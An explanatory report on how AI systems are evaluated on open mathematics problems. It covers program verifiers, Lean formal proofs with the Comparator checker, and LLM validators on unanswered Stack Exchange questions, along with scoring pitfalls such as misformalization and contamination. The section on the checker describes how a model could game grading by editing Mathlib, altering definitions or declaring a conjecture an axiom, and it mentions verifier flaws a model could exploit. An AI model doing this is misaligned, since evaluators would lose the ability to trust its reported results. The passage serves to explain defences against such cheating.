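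In Epoch AI's own tests, each model gets four attempts at every problem, each with web search, tools for running programs and up to a million tokens of output. Epoch AI waits for a mathematician to confirm an accepted solution before adding it to the headline count. It then retires the problem, because later models could look up the answer. For this reason it doesn't publish percentage scores for individual models, and the benchmark is not much use for comparing them.

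### A problem about hypergraphs

The first problem in the set that an AI system solved came from Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. It concerns *hypergraphs*, which are collections of points together with groups of those points. The aim is to include as many points as possible, with every point in at least one group. Whichever groups you select, at most *n* points may lie in exactly one of the selected groups.

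With a limit of 2, for example, you can fit three points, *a*, *b* and *c*, by using the groups {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}. Selecting either group gives a count of 2. Selecting both also gives 2, because *b* is then in both groups and isn't counted.

Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* has three versions of the task. The warm-up requires at least 64 points with a limit of 20 and no more than 20 groups, which people already knew how to do. The next version requires 66 points under the same conditions, which nobody had done. With 20 groups there are only 2²⁰ (about a million) possible selections, so a program can check a proposed solution by trying every one. But there are about 10³⁹⁷ ways to assign 66 labelled points to 20 groups, too many for a program to try.

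The full problem asks for an algorithm that beats the best known construction by a constant factor for every *n*, apart from some small ones. The known construction fits in *k*ₙ points, where *k*₁ = 1 and

*k*ₙ = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + *k*₍⌊*n*/2⌋₎ + *k*₍⌊(*n*+1)/2⌋₎.

The half-brackets mean rounding down. The formula gives 3 points for a limit of 2, as in the example, and 43 for a limit of 15. The improvement must appear by the time the limit reaches 15. For limits up to 100, the algorithm has to finish within ten minutes on a typical laptop.

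Brian and Paul Larson posed the conjecture in a 2019 paper and tried several times to prove it, without success. Brian estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried and that an expert would need one to three months. In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian confirmed the solution and planned to write it up for publication. He said he had wondered whether the same approach might work, but "it seemed hard to work out".

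Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 never did. This difference could be due to chance, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 32% chance of failing four times in a row. The solution was also public by then, so these successes are less impressive than the original one if the models could search the web, as they can in Epoch AI's July settings.

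### What has AI solved since?

By 31 July, when the set reached 50 problems, Epoch AI counted three that AI had solved. Two more solutions followed in August, and both raised the question of who deserved the credit.

One was a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a pattern of symmetries called the Mathieu group M23. Mathematicians had found such polynomials for all the other sporadic simple groups, and Epoch AI rated this last case a major advance. A team of mathematicians solved it with help from AI, and one of them said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI therefore recorded a human solution. The next day it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, based on a report that named three people and Claude.

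A verifier can't settle such questions, because it gives the same result whoever found the object. Epoch AI relies heavily on what the solvers say. The M23 team had described its own contribution in some detail, but the Hadamard team had published little about its method. The two decisions may therefore reflect how much each team disclosed more than how much of the work people did. In September Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and applied it to several earlier cases.

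Epoch AI has also changed its mind about which problems count. In March it removed a problem that already had an AI-generated solution, because it decided that no solution would be worth publishing by itself. In July it removed Brian's hypergraph problem, saying that in hindsight the problem had not been notable enough. The problem does fail the ten-year rule, since it dates from 2019. But Brian called the solution exciting, and removing problems after a model has solved them weakens the main advantage of rating them beforehand. If Epoch AI reconsiders solved problems more carefully than unsolved ones, its count will understate what AI has done.

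### What can go wrong when a program says yes or no?

A program can completely verify a Hadamard matrix, but many other checks provide only strong evidence. An algorithm that works on every number in the verifier's list could still fail on a number outside it. Epoch AI also allows problems where success would be very surprising without a breakthrough, such as factoring certain large whole numbers within a time limit. A model that did this would almost certainly have found something interesting, but its success would not prove that its method works in general.

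Twenty matching digits are weaker evidence for a formula with many adjustable numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each of ten constants, such as π and √2, by a whole number between −500 and 499 and adds the results. There are 10³⁰ possible sums, and roughly a million of them would match a given small number to 20 decimal places by chance. The formula for the spinor integral has only two terms and matches to 140 digits, so coincidence isn't a serious possibility. Wang and colleagues also derive it. In general, they treat an accepted formula as a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

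The verifier may also be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not detect correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singularities, which are points where the surface isn't smooth. Epoch AI had already changed that problem's prompt in June because the verifier couldn't handle one of the ways of submitting an answer.

The other problem was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself just once. Epoch AI had used this as its example of a breakthrough when it launched the pilot. Such an algorithm is hard to test because a program can check its answers only for knots where the correct answer is already known, and an algorithm that uses a shortcut might get all of those right.

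Testing a verifier on solved variants of a problem will catch ordinary bugs. It is less likely to show that the verifier mishandles a kind of solution nobody has thought of, and an open problem may well need such a solution. In the editorial board's comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Litt warns that some verifiers may test for something weaker than the problem asks, or have a flaw that a model can exploit. He concludes, "Human review will still be essential."

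Even a perfect verifier doesn't measure how much of the work was mathematical insight. Epoch AI warned at the launch that a company might solve a problem by running a well-designed search on a supercomputer for a month. Nechita guesses that the Hadamard matrix came from some mixture of new ideas, a strong model, a lot of computing power and a harness that kept improving near-solutions, but no one can tell the proportions from the matrix alone.

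### How many of the problems have a solution?

A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. If a model fails to find the object, the model may be too weak or the task may be impossible. The object may also exist but be too large for the verifier to handle. In September, Epoch AI removed a problem that asked for a counterexample in algebra because it was no longer confident that a small enough one existed.

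Epoch AI asked contributors for problems with at least an 80% chance of being solvable as stated, though many contributors were very unsure of their estimates. It leaves out problems where mathematicians generally believe no solution exists, such as finding an even number that breaks Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). But it includes some important problems where they have no settled view. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% of the set is unsolvable, and probably less than 40%.

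The share of unsolvable problems in a set greatly affects what a score means. If AI systems solve *s* of *N* problems, and a share *u* of the set is unsolvable, they have solved *s* / (*N*(1 − *u*)) of the solvable problems. For example, if they solve 12 of the 50 problems, they have solved 24% of the whole set.

| Unsolvable share of the 50 | Problems with a solution | Share of those that AI has solved | Unsolvable share of the remaining 38 |
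|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 40 | 30% | 26% |
| 30% | 35 | 34% | 39% |
| 40% | 30 | 40% | 53% |

The 12 solutions could therefore cover anywhere from 27% to 40% of the solvable problems. The uncertainty also grows as systems improve, because they remove only solvable problems from the set. If 40% of the original problems were unsolvable, they would already make up more than half of those remaining, and progress would stop at 30 solutions. An observer who didn't know this would think AI had reached the limit of its ability. Litt points out that nobody will know when the benchmark has run out of solvable problems.

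A system's failure to solve a problem can be some evidence that the problem is impossible, but only if the system is strong. Suppose a problem has an 80% chance of being solvable. If a system that can solve half of all such solvable problems fails on it, the chance falls to 67%. If the system can solve 90% of them, the chance falls to 29%. At present, systems still fail on many problems that have solutions, so their failures are weak evidence that any particular problem is impossible.

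HorizonMath has the same difficulty. An arbitrary constant may have no closed form in the permitted functions. In the record-breaking problem with seven rows of numbers, the table contains 105 differences, which must all be distinct, so its largest number can't be below 105. The best known table reaches 112. Getting to 111 is therefore not obviously impossible, but nobody has shown that it can be done.

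A model might also prove that the object doesn't exist, which could be more important than finding it. The verifier couldn't check such a proof, so Epoch AI would wait for mathematicians to accept it and then credit the AI if it had done most of the work. Tests in Lean avoid this limitation, since a model can either prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures in the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom.

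### Questions that a verifier cannot take

Most theorems say that something holds for every object of a certain kind, or that some object can't exist. As with Vera's lemma about cutting networks in half, a verifier can settle such a statement only if it is false. Romik's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, for which a verifier could check a counterexample but not a proof. In November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean.

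Verifiers also can't check proofs that show an object exists but not how to construct it, or work that consists of finding a good definition or building a theory. Epoch AI's problems skew towards combinatorics and number theory, where concrete objects are easier to specify. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI systems may be unusually good at such problems. AI systems can propose and test far more candidates than a person can, so doing well on constructions may not mean doing well in the rest of mathematics. To grade the rest, an evaluator needs proofs that a machine can check, or validators and people to judge the argument.

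## Can formal proof take the place of an answer key?

A proof written in the language Lean, called a *formal proof*, can settle the general statements that a verifier can't. A small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks its steps, so evaluators can pose an open problem without knowing the answer and grade a complete proof without referees.

Formal proof can nearly replace the answer key for conjectures that people can state in Lean. But someone has to translate the conjecture into Lean correctly, and a model that has the right idea can still fail because proofs in Lean are laborious to write.

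### Stating a conjecture in Lean

The Erdős–Straus conjecture is about writing 4/*n* as a sum of three different fractions that each have 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture is that this is possible for every whole number *n* above 2. One way to write it in Lean is:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
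  sorry
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers, ℚ for fractions, ∃ for "there exist" and ∧ for "and". `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the model has to supply.

The model may instead prove the negation, that for some *n* no such fractions exist. Almost every task is therefore solvable in principle, though Adamczewski and Bloom mention that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case nobody could prove or disprove it in Lean.

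Some problems require the solver to find a value rather than prove a given statement. In *Formal Conjectures*, the solver of such a problem fills in two placeholders, one for the answer and one for the proof that it is correct. Lean can check the proof, but a person still has to check that the answer is informative. If the problem is to find the smallest number with some property, for example, a model could define its answer as "the smallest number with that property" and have very little left to prove.

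FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, includes only statements to prove or disprove. One of its problems is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. Proving one would also disprove the other two, so a single discovery could earn three points.

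### What does the checker guarantee?

A model that controls the computer it works on has many ways to cheat. It could edit its copy of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, or change a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. It could also declare the conjecture an axiom.

To prevent this, Adamczewski and Bloom let only the text of the proof leave the model's workspace. A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, then compiles the proof in a separate, isolated environment with a clean copy of Lean. It accepts the proof only under these conditions:

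- The proof is of exactly the statement that the evaluators wrote, and every definition behind that statement is unchanged.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. This also catches any leftover `sorry`, because Lean treats it as an axiom.
- The kernel accepts every step when Comparator replays the whole proof from the beginning.

Evaluators still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the barrier around the environment. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs but expects false positives to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise.

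*OEIS Open* compared two checkers, SafeVerify and Comparator, on the same proofs. SafeVerify had accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 conjectures. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of these conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two other proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. The total fell to 144, a change of less than one percentage point. Both checkers rely on Lean's kernel, so their agreement is not evidence against a bug in the kernel.

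### A library of open and solved problems

*Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains and anyone can contribute to. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved research problems. The rest are supporting statements, such as textbook results and checks that a definition behaves as it should. Number theory and combinatorics account for over half of the collection.

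Contributors often state an open conjecture alongside cases that mathematicians have already settled, as with the Hadamard matrices. The settled cases also help catch mistakes. If a model disproves a case that mathematicians have proved, one of the Lean definitions is probably wrong.

The maintainers froze one set of 100 open conjectures and another of 100 statements with known answers to compare systems. The open set tests whether a system can discover a proof. The solved set mainly tests whether it can write one in Lean, since people have already proved these results on paper. The table gives some scores on the solved set. A model without tools has to write the whole proof in one go, while a model with tools can run Lean and correct its errors.

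| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with Lean tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |

The large gain from tools suggests that many failures without them came from errors in the Lean code rather than a lack of mathematical ability. Only 50 of the 100 statements are research problems, so the scores mix easy and hard material. Even if Claude Opus 5 proved all of the other 50, it must have proved at least 18 research problems to reach 68%.

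Contamination affects the solved set in two ways. A model's training data may include the published informal proof, and it may also include a Lean proof, since the collection has one for most of the supporting statements. The maintainers hide the Lean proofs during the test, but this doesn't help if the model learned them in training. A newer version of the solved set therefore uses only research problems that have no formal proof yet.

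Since freezing the open set, the maintainers have reclassified 17 of its 100 conjectures as solved. Most of these have new proofs, but three had already been settled in the literature, so at least 3% of the set was mislabelled. The maintainers correct such errors only in the next version, so scores on the same version remain comparable.

In early runs with modest budgets, three systems solved none of the problems in the open set. They were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind's specialised prover AlphaProof, and AlphaProof Nexus, a larger system built from the other two.

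### Hundreds of little-known conjectures

AlphaProof Nexus did better on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences such as the primes. Its developers started with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Google's Gemini model to choose 500 that were interesting but not famous. A Gemini-based agent then translated them into Lean. Eight were removed for technical reasons, leaving 492.

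AlphaProof Nexus works on a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some steps still missing. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise a sketch in response to Lean's error messages and can pass individual steps to AlphaProof. A smaller model ranks the sketches by how promising they look, so that the system works more on the higher-ranked ones. It settled 44 of the 492 conjectures, or 9%.

*OEIS Open* gave the same conjectures to general-purpose models with a much simpler harness. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported its remaining budget. The newest models got a larger budget but only a random subset of 100 conjectures.

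| System | Conjectures | Budget for each | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | Similar cost per solution | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | $200 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |

*OEIS Open* takes this as evidence that it may be better to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them. More elaborate harnesses and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers didn't raise the scores on the subset either. But the comparison with AlphaProof Nexus also involves different models, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody has run the simple harness with the older model on these conjectures, or the elaborate one with the newer models, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the harness and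 how much from the model.

Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost an average of $10 each, but that excludes the money spent on failures. If all 345 failed attempts used their full $50, the total would be about $127 per conjecture resolved, which is still very little for a new theorem.

Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by roughly ten percentage points, so returns diminished steeply. If that trend continued, raising Claude Fable 5's score from 44% to 54% would cost about $2,000 per conjecture.

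It is hard to judge research ability from these percentages because most of the conjectures have probably had little attention. For 47% of them, the OEIS entry for the sequence lists no links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of all the conjectures, and Gemini had been told to leave out famous problems. Citations of a sequence only roughly indicate how much work has gone into a conjecture about it, so some of these may have resisted serious effort, while others may have stayed open only because no specialist had spent even a few hours on them.

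### Sixty-eight problems chosen for difficulty

Problems posed by Paul Erdős vary just as widely. AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems that were available at the time and resolved nine. Those nine statements belong to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously settled. For some of the others, the system proved only one part or a variant. Bloom has criticised using the full list of problems on his website as a benchmark, partly because many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods.

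For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the most difficult and interesting of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a solution found by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, 50 of which already had Lean statements in *Formal Conjectures*. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the results.

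Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use mathematical software and the same offline library of papers, which ends in 2022. In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, settled none.

One of the two, problem 126, is about how many primes divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of *n* whole numbers. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*, and Erdős asked whether it always grows faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it does, growing at least as fast as the square root of *n*. The attempt cost $247 and took 16 hours.

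The other was a disproof. Problem 74 concerns infinite networks that are almost two-colourable. In such a network, you can take any *n* points, delete a few links, and then colour the points with two colours so that linked points differ. The number of deletions allowed grows with *n*, but may grow extremely slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly this number grew, such a network could still need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra showed, at a cost of $218, that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough.

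A verifier could not have graded that disproof, even though it gave a counterexample. The counterexample is a rate of growth, and confirming that it works requires proving a statement about every network that satisfies the condition.

The budget limit also affected the score. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the harness charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that ran to the limit had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405. Without this correction, the score would have been three. They acknowledge that the model might have worked differently if it had been shown its true budget, since it was still shown about $140 remaining when it had spent $300.

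### What can two solutions out of 68 show?

If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 1% to 10% for a model that solved two and 0% to about 5% for a model that solved none. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone aren't enough to conclude that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models.

Epoch AI made further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets or a different harness. These were less systematic, and Adamczewski and Bloom don't count them towards the score. Together with the benchmark run, they cost over $220,000 and brought the number of conjectures solved to five. The table includes attempts from the benchmark run. Its last row covers the 56 unsolved conjectures that the model attempted two to five times, and leaves out the other seven.

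| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | – |

The repeated attempts are much better evidence that the models differ. The other four models each tried problem 74 once and failed. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all five attempts outside the benchmark run, each time for less than $300. If all five models were equally good at this problem, the chance that all five successes would be GPT-6 Astra's would be 1 in 126. Problem 126 shows the same pattern.

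They also suggest that the benchmark score is fairly stable. If Epoch AI reran the test, GPT-6 Astra would probably solve problems 74 and 126 again, and probably nothing else, since every success on the other three problems cost more than $300. The 172 failures imply an average success rate of at most about 2% per attempt on those 56 problems. So the model can solve a couple of problems almost every time and nearly all the others almost never, even though its overall score of 3% could be misread as a 3% chance on each.

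The interval of 1% to 10% is only a rough estimate of how the model would do on other problems of this standard, because Bloom picked the problems by hand and they aren't entirely independent. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight could conceivably settle all seven.

The cost per solution depends on which attempts you count. Adamczewski and Bloom put it at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Across all attempts, it was at least $44,000. The additional attempts produced three more solutions for about $200,000, although part of that money went to solving the same problems again.

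### What if the Lean statement is wrong?

A *misformalization* is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the original problem. A very small slip can cause one. In the Lean version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture above, the symbol ℚ makes Lean treat the division as a fraction. Without it, Lean would divide whole numbers and round down. For every *n* above 4, 4/*n* would then be 0, and so would 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which turns the equation into 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For *n* = 3 or 4, the left side would be 1, and choosing *x* = 1 would satisfy the equation. The checker would therefore accept a proof of the misformalized conjecture that is only a few lines long.

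Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misformalizations. In nearly half of them, the Lean translation misrepresented the original, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from overlooking how Lean treats some object. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but in Lean a polynomial also has coefficients beyond its highest power, all equal to zero, so no polynomial could meet the condition. Other errors came from the source, such as a question that left out the intended restriction to sufficiently large numbers.

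The maintainers use AI provers to find these mistakes. A surprisingly easy proof or disproof is often a sign that the statement contains a mistake, so someone inspects every claimed solution to an open conjecture. An audit of the first solved set still found that at least 14 of its 100 statements did not match the original problems. Seven differed slightly from the original but were no easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the original. Only those three could give a system undeserved credit, so the effect on the scores was small.

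The same error rate would matter much more on a harder test. Suppose that 3 of 100 statements are too weak and a model solves all three. If it also solves 30% of the correct statements, about 9% of its solutions are to the wrong problem. If it solves only 3% of them, about 51% are. Accepting disproofs makes this worse, since a statement that a mistranslation has made impossible to prove may be easy to disprove.

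*OEIS Open* took its 492 statements from the developers of AlphaProof Nexus without checking them further. People had reviewed the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved and found no errors in how they were formalized. This is reassuring because such errors tend to make a problem easier, so they should be more common among the solved conjectures. But Claude Opus 4.8 resolved more than three times as many, and some of its extra solutions may be to faulty statements. *OEIS Open* argues that the benchmark would still be useful for comparing models, because a faulty statement is unlikely to favour one model strongly over another.

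The risk seems lower for the five Erdős solutions, since Bloom has studied them all closely enough to write summaries of the arguments. It is also lower when a statement is short and relies on well-used definitions. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) give an example from the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Four days after the release, they noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements as a whole matched the original problems.

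### Correct proofs that never reach the checker

A model can solve a problem and still score zero because it fails to write the solution in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cites a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. Someone has to prove such a theorem in Lean before a Lean proof can use it, even though a paper can cite it in one line.

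This makes a low score ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra's failures on FrontierMath Erdős could include some correct arguments that it couldn't turn into Lean within the budget, and the score doesn't show how many. Adamczewski and Bloom think that scores could substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. Evaluators could roughly estimate the number by asking specialists to read the notes from a sample of failed attempts, though that would bring back some of the refereeing that Lean was supposed to replace.

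OpenAI's October release gives some idea of how large the gap can be. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more Lean proofs as they become available. At the time of release, Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results. A test that accepted only Lean proofs would have given no credit for the other 58%, though some of those results may not deserve any. OpenAI has acknowledged that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech and colleagues count three proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn by 10 October.

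Formal tests also miss some kinds of progress. Neither *OEIS Open* nor FrontierMath Erdős gives credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, although mathematicians would often accept that as the final answer for now. Problems that depend on concepts missing from Mathlib are hard to include. *Formal Conjectures* includes 251 files of extra definitions and results to widen the range of problems it can cover.

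Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct without making it understandable. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. A proof checker also can't determine whether any of these proofs contains a new idea.

### What happens after someone solves a problem?

Each solution to an open problem can end up in the training data of later models. On its FrontierMath Erdős page, Epoch AI counts 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That is a quarter of the set in two months. That share isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%, because people outside Epoch AI could use any model, spend any amount and make as many attempts as they liked.

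Adamczewski and Bloom's remedy is to leave out conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff, but this hasn't been necessary so far. As of late October, the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before any of the solutions appeared.

When filtering does become necessary, it will remove useful evidence. For a model with a cutoff in November 2026, the evaluator would have to remove at least those 17 conjectures, leaving at most 51. Both of GPT-6 Astra's successes are among the 17, so it would score 0 on the rest, the same as the four models it beat. The filtered set could still show that a new model is better than all five, but it would no longer show any difference between GPT-6 Astra and the other four.

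The filter also depends on knowing when a solution became available to a model's developer. A company that solves a problem internally could train its next model on the proof before publishing it. OpenAI's unreleased model must have found its October proofs some time before the company released them, and outsiders can't tell whether other OpenAI models were trained on them in the meantime. Yao and colleagues' rule, which leaves out any problem that a related model helped to solve, would deal with this but shorten the list further.

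Evaluators can also replace solved problems with new ones. *Formal Conjectures* has already released a second set of 100 open conjectures, on which every system starts with a score of zero. There are enough little-known conjectures to continue this for years. The problems in FrontierMath Erdős will be much harder to replace, because Bloom had already picked the ones he thought best from the hundreds still open.

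## Who can grade an answer when nobody knows the truth?

Answers to many open questions can't readily be checked with a verifier or Lean. Examples include the title of a half-remembered science-fiction novel and a proof in a field whose basic concepts nobody has yet defined in Lean. First Proof's blind referees could compare each submission with a human solution. An open question has no such solution, so the evaluator has to use validators, find people who can judge the answers, or both.

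### Five hundred unanswered questions

UQ, the set of unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, combines validators with human review. Nie and colleagues started with about three million questions from 80 of the network's sites and narrowed them down in three stages. The first stage used simple rules to keep questions that were at least two years old, had no answers, and had many views and votes for their site, which left 33,916.

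GPT-4o then tried to answer each question, and o4-mini judged the result. A question passed if o4-mini rated it clear, answerable in principle and objective, and estimated at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o's answer was right and at most a 70% chance that an expert could solve it. People reviewed the remaining 7,685 questions and kept 500.

Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions*, the project's web page, classes 395 of the 500 questions as science, a category that includes mathematics. One is to find the largest volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. But thousands of people may have viewed a question without any of them working on it seriously, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a system that searches the web well might quickly answer some of the questions.

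### How the validators work

The standard validator uses o3 to screen answers with three checks before people read them. It first works out which question the answer seems to address and compares that with the real question, which can catch an answer to an easier problem. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It runs each check three times, and the answer has to pass every time.

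To measure how well this works, Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers. They took 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, collected answers from five models, and hid the correct answers from the validators. Only about 13% of the models' answers were right. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Validator | Right answers it accepted | Accepted answers that were right | Verdicts that were correct |
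|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 13% | 22% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 21% | 58% |
| o3, three checks | 34% | 31% | 82% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three checks, both must accept | 25% | 40% | 85% |
| Reject every answer | 0% | – | 87% |

The last column is a poor guide to usefulness, because a validator that rejected everything would have given more correct verdicts than any the researchers built. The third column matters more to a reviewer. With Claude's simple prompt, the accepted answers were no more likely to be right than the full set. With the strictest validator, they were about three times as likely to be right, but that validator also rejected three-quarters of the right answers.

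Nie and colleagues built validators because they expected models to be better at judging hard answers than at producing them. In their tests, o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but gave a correct verdict on 65% of other models' answers. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would give a correct verdict half the time but almost never a correct answer.

They also found that validation improved faster than answering as models got stronger. Part of that improvement came from stronger models rejecting more answers, which helps when most answers are wrong. But stronger models also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a simple prompt, o3-mini accepted 97% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones, while o3 accepted 78% and 45%.

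Models also overrated their own answers and those of models from the same company. The three-check version of o3 largely removed this bias. Rankings were still unstable, and four different models came first depending on which of six validators graded the answers. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by the answers that people confirm.

### Why most accepted answers can be wrong

If right answers are rare, most of the answers that even a fairly good validator accepts will be wrong. Suppose a model answers 2,000 open questions and gets 5% of them right. A validator that accepts 85% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones will accept 85 of the 100 right answers and 380 of the 1,900 wrong ones. Only 85 of the 465 accepted answers, or 18%, are right.

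In general, if a share *b* of the answers is right, and the validator accepts a share *t* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

*b*·*t* / (*b*·*t* + (1 − *b*)·*f*).

The table keeps *t* at 85% and *f* at 20%.

| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 81% |

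The same validator is therefore much more useful on moderately hard questions than on very hard ones. If only 5% of all answers are right, it would have to accept about 4.5% of wrong answers, rather than 20%, for half of the answers it accepts to be right.

If the validator's mistakes were independent, running it twice would almost achieve this, because it would then accept only 4% of wrong answers. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes. When Nie and colleagues had o3 run each check five times instead of three, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 31% to 26%.

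### What people found when they checked

The validator accepted answers from o3-pro, the best model in the original tests, on 75 of the 500 questions, or 15%. Across all the models, it accepted at least one answer to 144 questions. People checked answers to 91 of these and confirmed a correct one for 10, including six in mathematics and one about old computers.

That is a success rate of 11%, compared with 31% for the same validator on Humanity's Last Exam. The true share of accepted answers that were right is probably higher, because reviewers find it easier to refute a wrong answer than to confirm a right one, and so finish the wrong ones first. The rate would be 7% if none of the 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer and 44% if all of them did.

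The count of ten also leaves out any right answers that the validator rejected. On the exam questions, the validator rejected nearly two right answers for each one it accepted. If the same were true on UQ, the models would have solved more questions than the ten counted.

Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The validator couldn't look them up because it used a reasoning model without web search. A person can often refute such an answer in minutes, so giving the validator a search tool would probably save reviewers a lot of work.

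The UQ website lets anyone review an answer by saying whether it is correct and how confident they are. It also invites the people who asked the questions, who have a good reason to care about the answers. Nie and colleagues thank 24 of these people for helping to verify answers to questions they had asked. Nie and colleagues expected the early reviewers to be mostly AI researchers and hobbyists, who often lack the expertise to judge an answer in a specialised field.

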